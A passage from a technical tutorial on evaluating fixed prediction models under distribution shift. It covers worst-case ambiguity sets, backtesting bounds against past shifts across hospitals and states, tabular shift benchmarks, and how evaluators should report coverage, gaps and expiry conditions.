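When M is large, the average of any quantity that depends on X and U moves by a normally distributed amount, and the standard deviation of that amount is the same multiple of the quantity's own standard deviation for every quantity. Call the multiple δ. The accidents don't favour recorded characteristics over unrecorded ones, so an analyst can estimate δ from the recorded ones and apply it to the rest. In samples of n_P and n_Q people, the standardised difference between two averages has a variance of

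1/n_P + 1/n_Q + δ²

where the first two terms are ordinary sampling error.

The model also shows how much an adversary adds. Suppose there are 100 pieces and the random multipliers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The shift then measures about 0.02 nats. An adversary with 0.02 nats to spend can raise the average loss by about 0.2 standard deviations by moving every piece in the harmful direction. When the pieces move at random, their effects mostly cancel, and the average loss typically moves by 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth as much. (This comparison is not in the paper.)

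Applying the result to a prediction model requires some care. In the experiments, chance decided who received which treatment, and that part of the data doesn't shift between sites. It adds to the residual variation without adding to the shift, which is why the model predicts a conditional shift smaller than the input shift. A diagnostic model's loss usually has no such fixed part, so the two shifts should be about the same size. The number of recorded variables matters as well, because a few variables give a poor estimate of δ. Under the random-shift model, a 95% range for the ratio would then run to about 2.1 in each direction with twenty uncorrelated variables and to 4.3 with only two. (These multiples follow from the model's formulas and are not in the paper.)

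Suppose a second hospital has the same three groups as the first, in the mix 55/30/15, so reweighting predicts an error of 11.75%. Suppose also that twenty recorded variables typically differ between the hospitals by 0.12 standard deviations. The loss has a standard deviation of about 0.28 within the groups. The allowance for unrecorded change is then 0.12 × 0.28 × 2.1, or about 7 percentage points, so the error at the second hospital should lie between about 5% and 19%. This range is wide, but it stays below the 20% threshold even with the allowance for unrecorded change.

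All the evidence comes from laboratories that were trying to copy one another. The Pipeline project invited laboratories that had access to people in whom the original finding should recur, and the laboratories in Many Labs 1 volunteered. Jin and colleagues restrict their claim to differences that arise naturally despite efforts at consistency. They exclude deliberate differences, such as one site recruiting students and another middle-aged people, or someone changing the experimental materials. A hospital that rewrites its diagnostic criteria changes outcomes without changing patients' ages or incomes, so an evaluator who relied on a small t_X would underestimate the shift. Applicants who game a score and attackers can cause the same problem. An evaluator can use the ratio for drift between similar hospitals, but should test a known change of policy separately.

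### Calibrating the set from data

Two methods from 2026 use data to shape the set of allowed shifts. Both are meant to improve decisions under uncertainty, so their experiments measure the quality of decisions and predictions and do not test a bound on a finished model.

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from a model that forecasts a whole distribution of outcomes, such as how long a power cut will last. A transport-based set around a bad forecast has to be very large before it contains the truth, and it then contains many implausible distributions as well. Their method corrects the forecast's systematic errors and moves the whole set with it:

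1. For each case kept out of training, compute the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the one observed. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate how the probabilities are actually distributed in each context, such as a given kind of weather. Call the cumulative distribution G.
3. Move each outcome from its forecast probability level p to the level G⁻¹(p).

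Suppose only 30% of actual power cuts are shorter than the forecast's median of four hours, and the forecast's 30th percentile is two hours. Then G(0.5) is 0.3, and the method moves an outcome of two hours to four. It applies the same move to every distribution in the set, so distances between outcomes change along with the centre.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the moved set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α if its radius is

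(range of outcomes) × ( r + √( ln(4/α) / (2m) ) )

Here r bounds the error in the estimate of G, and m is the number of scenarios drawn from the forecast. For power cuts of up to 48 hours, with α = 10%, m = 1,000 and r = 0.05, the radius is about 4.5 hours. These example figures are not in the paper. A radius in hours is easier for an engineer to interpret than one in nats.

The method was tested on a utility's records of power cuts in Indianapolis from 2014 to 2024, with a planner deciding each month how much to prepare. Each decision was scored by its regret, the extra cost compared with a planner who knew the outcome. Robust decisions based on a fixed forecast became more and more conservative over the years. Retraining the forecast regularly reduced this problem but left the decisions sensitive to changes over time. The new method had lower and steadier regret for most of the period,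 including for the most severe power cuts. Part of this gain comes from correcting the forecast, since a version that moved only the centre of the set often did about as well.

The guarantee covers the distribution that produced the calibration cases. Its radius shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, so it protects against a flawed forecast of present conditions, not a change in them. In the power-cut study, Zhou and colleagues set the radius by its performance over the previous twelve months, so their choice also relies on past conditions.

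Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, deal with another kind of shift, in which a fraction ε of future cases may be anything at all. Robust statisticians have used this assumption since the 1960s, but it makes the worst-case loss infinite whenever losses have no upper limit. The remedy is to learn from the data a region, the bulk, that contains nearly all cases, and to let the adversary place the fraction ε anywhere inside it. The worst-case loss is then

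(1 − ε) × (average loss in the bulk) + ε × (highest loss in the bulk)

and a separate term allows for the few cases outside. To find the bulk, the analyst uses one part of the data to define a score, such as the distance from a typical case. The analyst then sorts the scores of the remaining m cases and sets the cut-off slightly higher than the target requires, to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the extra allowance is 4.3 percentage points, so a bulk that must hold 94% of the population needs a cut-off at the 98.3rd percentile of the scores. (These figures follow from the paper's formula.)

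In the test closest to a real shift, the method trained a house-price model on the eastern half of California and applied it to the westernmost fifth. The average error was about $107,000, compared with $123,000 for the best competing robust method and $127,000 for ordinary training on absolute errors.

For a fixed model, ε is easier to discuss than a radius, because people can imagine one case in ten going wrong. But with right-or-wrong losses, the worst-case error again depends on the model only through its error rate. A classifier with an error of 10% reaches 20% when ε is 11%, whatever variables it depends on. The data determine only the region, and Chen and colleagues state that the true fraction of contaminated cases can't be identified from the training data alone. In the housing study, they chose ε by holding out blocks of the eastern region in turn, which works to the extent that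 shifts within the east resemble the shift from east to west.

### What several sites can't reveal

Even data from many training sites may not determine the worst-case loss. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (NeurIPS 2024), Kostin, Gnecco and Yang study linear models under shifts that can go in directions in which the training sites never differed. Several values of the worst-case loss are then compatible with the data, and more cases from the same sites don't narrow them down. They propose using the highest of these values, and prove that existing robust training methods fall short of the best achievable result by this standard. On gene-expression data, those methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from unseen environments.

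A small example shows what stays hidden. A model predicts the severity Y of an illness by setting it equal to a blood marker X. In one possible world, the marker causes the illness:

Y = X + noise

In another, a hidden infection H causes both:

X = H and Y = H + noise

The noise has a variance of 1, so the model's average squared error is 1 under either explanation. Hospitals with sicker patients have higher values of both X and Y, but the error there is still 1. Even a thousand such hospitals would produce the same data under either explanation.

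Now suppose a new drug raises the marker by 2 in every patient. In the first world, severity rises with it and the error remains 1. In the second, severity doesn't change and the error becomes 1 + 2², or 5. An evaluator who has only the existing hospital data has to report 5 as the worst case. Data from a single hospital that already uses the drug would show which world is the real one. Without such a hospital, the evaluator can still calculate how large a change would keep the error acceptable. If the error must not exceed 2, the marker can rise by at most 1 for reasons unrelated to the infection. A pharmacologist can judge better than a statistician whether the drug will stay within that limit.

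## Checking the set against shifts that happened, and reporting the result

A pharmacologist's limit on a blood marker and a manager's count of hospital beds are both predictions about what can change. An evaluator can backtest such predictions by computing a worst-case loss using only data from before a past date, then comparing it with the loss after that date.

### Running a backtest

1. Choose a cut-off date, or set aside the data from some sites.
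2. Using only the remaining data, choose which variables may change, in what form and how far, and write these choices down.
3. Compute the worst-case loss of the fixed model. This is the bound.
4. Measure the model's loss in the later period or at the other sites.
5. Reweight the earlier data to the mix that really occurred, and compare the loss this predicts with the measured one.

The second step is easy to get wrong because the evaluator often already knows what happened. An evaluator who has read that home visits changed after 2015 will include home visits in a test of the health-survey classifiers. The sepsis study had a similar problem, because the subpopulation share that matched the second hospital came from that hospital's records.

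The fifth step helps to explain a failure. Take the three-group hospital again, with a 60/30/10 mix of patients with no, one and several chronic illnesses and error rates of 5%, 10% and 40%. Its owners want to use the model at ten other hospitals. Old records suggest that no group will be more than 1.5 times as common as at the first hospital, so they allow every mix within that limit. The worst one is 40/45/15, with an error of 12.5%. The model's error then turns out to be 10.5% at nine of the hospitals and 14.5% at the tenth. (The example and its arithmetic come from no published study.)

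The tenth hospital has a mix of 55/30/15, which lies inside the set. Reweighting the first hospital's data to that mix predicts an error of 11.75%, which is 2.75 points below the observed error. With 5,000 patients at each hospital, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so the error rates within the groups must be higher there. The owners need to find out why the model does worse on similar patients, and whether it could happen elsewhere, instead of allowing larger changes in the mix.

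### Coverage and gap

Coverage is how often the observed loss lies within the bound, which here is at nine of the ten hospitals. The gap is the bound minus the observed loss, which is 2 points at those nine hospitals and −2 at the tenth. Neither is informative alone. A bound of 100% error has perfect coverage but is useless, and a bound equal to the ordinary test error may have an average gap of zero even if half of the observed losses exceed it.

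Suppose the owners had instead allowed shifts to any two thirds of the first hospital's patients. The bound would have been 15%, which covers all ten hospitals, with an unneeded margin of 4.5 points at nine of them and 0.5 at the tenth, or 41 points in total. The narrower set has 18 points of unneeded margin and 2 points of shortfall. The broad set is therefore the better choice only if a point of shortfall does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a point of unneeded margin.

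Most evaluators have too few shifts to measure coverage well. Subbaswamy and colleagues developed their method partly because collecting several independent data sets often costs too much. Even ten successes out of ten are weak evidence, since a set with 75% coverage would produce them about once in 18 tries. To rule out coverage below 95% at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs 59 successes in a row.

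These calculations also assume that the shifts are independent. If ten hospitals change their software in the same week, the evaluator has seen something closer to one shift than to ten. Comparing every pair of sites doesn't produce independent shifts, because the pairs share sites. Fifty sites give 2,450 ordered pairs, but one unusual site appears in 98 of them.

With so few shifts, the evaluator should list every gap, not only the average. Giving the sampling error of each observed loss also helps, because the loss at a small new site can exceed the bound by chance.

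### Tracing coverage as the radius grows

A simulation can show how coverage depends on the size of the set, because its designer knows the true loss after the shift. In *Welfare at Risk*, Lambros and Melo (2026) simulated the effects of an economic policy on eight groups of consumers. Their target was the average change in welfare among the worst-off quarter of the population, with each person assigned their group's average. Lower values are worse, so a bound covers the true value if it is at or below that value.

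Lambros and Melo then moved half of the population share of the two groups that did best under the policy to the two that did worst. The average for the worst-off quarter became −0.206. A calculation that ignored the shift gave −0.091, less than half of the real harm.

The bound allows for a shift by taking the worst case over all mixes within a radius ρ of the original one, where distance is a χ² divergence equal to half the Pearson divergence. The real shift was 0.080 by this measure. With the original mix known exactly, the bound covered the true value at any radius of 0.028 or more, because the real shift was less harmful than the worst shift of its size.

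They also estimated the original mix from samples of 40, 150 and 600 people, with 300 simulated samples of each size. Coverage was close to zero at a radius of zero, whatever the sample size, and rose smoothly as the radius grew. The table compares the radius that gave 95% coverage with the one that a formula in the paper recommends for sampling error alone. (The values in the middle column follow from that formula and are not in the paper.)

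| Sample size | Radius for sampling error alone | Radius at which coverage reached 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.176 | about 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.047 | about 0.09 |
| 600 | 0.012 | about 0.06 |

A radius chosen for sampling error alone is nearly large enough with 40 people, but only by coincidence. With 600 people, it is less than half of the 0.028 that the shift requires even without sampling error.

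The experiment doesn't show that anyone can choose the right radius in advance. Lambros and Melo created the shift, so they knew its size and that only the mix of groups had changed. Judged by coverage alone, the largest radius tried would also look best, although they show separately that the bound weakens steadily as the radius grows. The test also concerns group averages, and a bound that covers the group figure may still be too optimistic about individuals. In the same simulated economy before the shift, the average change among the worst-off individuals was about 0.05 to 0.14 lower than the figure based on group averages.

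### Real shifts in tabular data

Benchmarks of real shifts can show which changes do the most damage. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from public data, each with a shift to a different kind of person, place or institution. They measured the drop in accuracy for a well-tuned model built from decision trees. Six of the tasks show the range:

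| What the model predicts | What differs in the new data | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.49 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Outside estimate of risk | 22.58 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.46 |
| Death of an intensive-care patient | Type of insurance | 6.30 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.05 |
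| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.25 |

The median drop across all 15 tasks is 5.12 points. It can't be used to estimate the drop from a typical shift, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which strong ordinary models showed a statistically significant difference in accuracy.

The drop was strongly related to how much the proportion of positive outcomes changed. Across tasks and models, this change and accuracy on the original data together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new data. An evaluator therefore has good reason to let the outcome's frequency change in at least one version of the test. But the frequency can change for several reasons. If more patients have sepsis, the hospital may be admitting older patients, or patients of the same age may be sicker. Gardner and colleagues note that almost all real shifts mix changes in the inputs, the outcomes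 and the relation between them.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied many more shifts of a single kind. They trained models on census data from one US state and tested them on another, predicting income, whether a person had moved house, and public health insurance coverage. This gave 2,550 pairs of states for each of the three tasks and 7,650 in all, though they all come from the same 51 places. They used the method of Cai and colleagues to split each loss of performance into a part due to a change in the inputs and a part due to a change in the outcome given the inputs.

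Zeng and colleagues describe changes in how the outcome relates to the inputs as prevalent in tabular data, because tables often omit variables that affect the outcome. In image collections, people tend to label the same picture the same way everywhere, so changes in the inputs are more common. A set that lets only the recorded inputs change is therefore risky for tabular data. It can have a small gap in years when the outcome's relation to the inputs is stable, then fail badly when that relation changes.

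### What the benchmarks say about training

Both benchmarks also include models trained against a worst case. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including three that minimise the loss over a set of shifted distributions, and found that none consistently beat the ordinary baselines. The worst-case methods sometimes reduced the drop in accuracy, but when they did, accuracy on the original data was also lower. A smaller drop is not an advantage by itself, because a model that falls from 80% to 75% still beats one that falls from 76% to 74%.

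In a 2024 paper, Zeng and colleagues tested 22 algorithms, including five that train against a worst case. Two of the team, Liu and Namkoong, had worked with Wang and Cui on WhyShift, a 2023 benchmark of shifts in tabular data. The 2024 paper cites earlier benchmark work that found worst-case training ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

The new results are consistent with that finding but don't isolate it. In the most successful approach, a language model turned each row of the table into a list of numbers, and a small neural network made predictions from that list. Among pairs of states where the best method led by more than one percentage point, this approach won 85% of the time for income, 78% for moving house and 45% for insurance. The methods that used the original columns, both ordinary and worst-case-trained, therefore together won at most 15%, 22% and 55% of the time.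 But the most successful approach also had richer inputs, so its success doesn't show how worst-case training compares with ordinary training on the same inputs.

Poor results for worst-case training don't show that worst-case evaluation fails. A training method can do poorly because its set of shifts is too large, because it gives up too much ordinary accuracy, or because it uses a neural network where decision trees do better. An evaluation fails if its bound doesn't hold or if it ranks models in the wrong order, and neither benchmark reports a bound for a fixed model. An evaluator could use their data to compute a bound in each state and check it against the other states, as long as the analysis treats pairs that share a state as related.

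A few labelled cases from a new site are also more useful for training than for evaluation. When Zeng and colleagues adjusted the small network on 32 labelled people from the new state, its performance on the insurance task rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points across the 500 worst pairs and 1.2 points across all pairs. But 32 people are too few to check a bound, because with a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 5 points.

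### Checking a ranking instead of a bound

Someone who only has to choose between models can ask an easier question, namely whether the most stable one also does best after a shift. The queueing study by Namkoong and colleagues is a check of this kind. In its 2022 version, the three scheduling policies had these results on the original data, with a cost of about 3,721 as the threshold:

| Policy | Mean cost | Stability (nats) |
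|---|---|---|
| Index rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| Learned policy | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| First-come-first-served | 2,337 | 0.108 |

Another version of the study has the same order, but a much larger difference between the first two policies (0.212 against 0.157 nats).

Namkoong and colleagues then simulated five changes: a gradual rise in arrivals, a sudden rise, a gradual slowdown in service, a rise and a slowdown together, and a cyclical rise and fall in arrivals. They ran each policy 100,000 times under each change. The index rule held up better than the learned policy, although it had no advance information about the changes and kept using the original service rates to choose the next job.

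The ranking was therefore useful, although a difference of 0.011 nats was little indication of how large the advantage would be. Four of the five changes made the system busier, which is the direction an adversary looking for high costs would choose. Stability might have been a poorer guide to changes that affected the three types of job differently.

This check doesn't show whether 0.236 nats is safe, because that depends on how large real shifts are. By definition, no shift smaller than a policy's unrestricted stability can raise its expected cost above the threshold, so a failure below that size could only come from sampling error. If the stability figure is restricted, such a failure could also mean that something the evaluator held fixed has changed.

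### The worst shift depends on the loss

A backtest can also mislead if it measures the wrong loss. Hospitals and public agencies often use predictions to decide who gets something scarce, and a model can make many errors without changing who gets it. If the model overstates everyone's risk by the same amount, it may wrongly label many people as high-risk but still rank the right people first.

Ren and colleagues describe an emergency department with a treatment in limited supply and two types of patient. Outcomes for the first type are very hard to predict, but these patients almost never need intensive treatment. Patients of the second type are easier to predict, but their needs vary widely. A search for the shift with the most prediction errors finds one where most patients are the first type, and any allocation is then about equally good. The shift that most harms the allocation brings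 in more patients of the second type.

Ren and colleagues used US census data to predict employment and income. In the main allocation problem, a decision maker has a fixed number of places and wants to give them to people who are unemployed or have low incomes. The loss is the shortfall compared with an allocation made with perfect knowledge. They trained two models for each state and task, one with an ordinary loss and one with a loss designed for allocation decisions, 300 in total.

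The shift set let the adversary change both the weight of each state and the weights of the people within a state, with a separate limit on each. Ren and colleagues found the worst shift for one loss at a time, then measured the other losses under it. The table shows how much of the worst-case allocation loss an evaluator would see after using another measure to search for the worst shift. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors most heavily.

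| Task and training | Shift worst for misclassification | Shift worst for cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, ordinary training | 11% | 68% |
| Employment, training for the decision | 33% | 10% |
| Income above or below $50,000, ordinary training | 14% | 85% |
| Income above or below $50,000, training for the decision | 24% | 45% |

In the third case, an evaluator who searched for the shift with the lowest accuracy would therefore find only about a seventh of the possible damage to the allocation. Cross-entropy was a better substitute in three of the four cases but a very poor one in the other. Searching with the loss that matters for the decision is safer.

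This is harder to compute because the effect of adding one person depends on who else is competing for a place. Ren and colleagues use an approximate search. On small problems with eight people, it always found at least 60% of the loss that a standard solver found, and usually more than 80%. A figure from such a search is the loss under a damaging shift that the evaluator found, and a worse shift may exist.

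The experiments also let the adversary reweight individual people, so some of these worst cases may be implausible. The experiments show that the worst cases differ, but not which is more likely to occur. *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization* (2026) addresses the same concern in training, with a loss that protects decisions against a transport-based set of shifts.

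### What the evaluator should report

The report should describe the set in words that people at the site can check, so that readers can disagree with the restriction without repeating the whole analysis. For example, "No group of patients will be more than 1.5 times as common as at the first hospital" is much easier to dispute than a radius in nats.

The report should then state what the evaluator held fixed and why. In the ten-hospital example, the evaluator held the error rate within each group fixed, perhaps because all the hospitals use the same scanners and coding rules. The tenth hospital was an exception to that assumption, so the report must mention this exception beside the reason.

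The evaluator should report both the worst shift and its result, here a 40/45/15 mix and an error of 12.5%. The evaluator should also name the loss, say whether the search was exact, and give a confidence interval. Because a narrow set can give false confidence, the evaluator should include the result for at least one wider set. In this example, the wider set allows any two thirds of the patients, and the error rises to 15%. Readers who doubt that error rates within groups will stay the same can use the higher figure.

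The report should include the backtest whether or not it went well. It should state how many shifts the evaluator checked, how many were plausibly independent, and the gap for each shift. A reader learns more from "nine of ten hospitals, with one shortfall of 2 points" than from "90% coverage".

Finally, the report should state the conditions under which the result lapses. Some are events, such as the introduction of a new scanner or coding system. Others are numerical thresholds, such as the share of patients with several illnesses rising above 15%. An expiry date is also useful, since slow changes may never trigger the other conditions. The report should name the person who will watch for these conditions, or they will have little effect.

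### Signs that the evaluation has gone wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every model fails | The set is too broad, or some cases are hard for any model | Run the same test on current practice, and look at how noisy the worst cases are |
| The ranking copies ordinary accuracy | The adversary is choosing individual errors | Shuffle the losses among the cases and repeat the test |
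| The worst shift is absurd | The form of the change is too free | Ask people at the site which part of it is impossible, and why |
| Outcomes exceed the bound | The shift was too large, or something fixed has changed | Reweight the old data to the new mix and see how much of the loss remains unexplained |

The second sign does not prove a fault, because the most accurate model may also be the most robust. Shuffling the errors helps to tell the two cases apart. When the three-group hospital randomly reassigns its model's errors among all its patients, every group has an error rate of about 10%. The unrestricted stability is still 0.044 nats, but the test that changes only the mix of groups gives a very different result, because almost no change of mix can now raise the error.

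If the last sign appears, the owners need to run a new backtest after they repair the set. If they widen the set until it covers the tenth hospital, that hospital can no longer count as a success, so they need to check the revised set at an eleventh.
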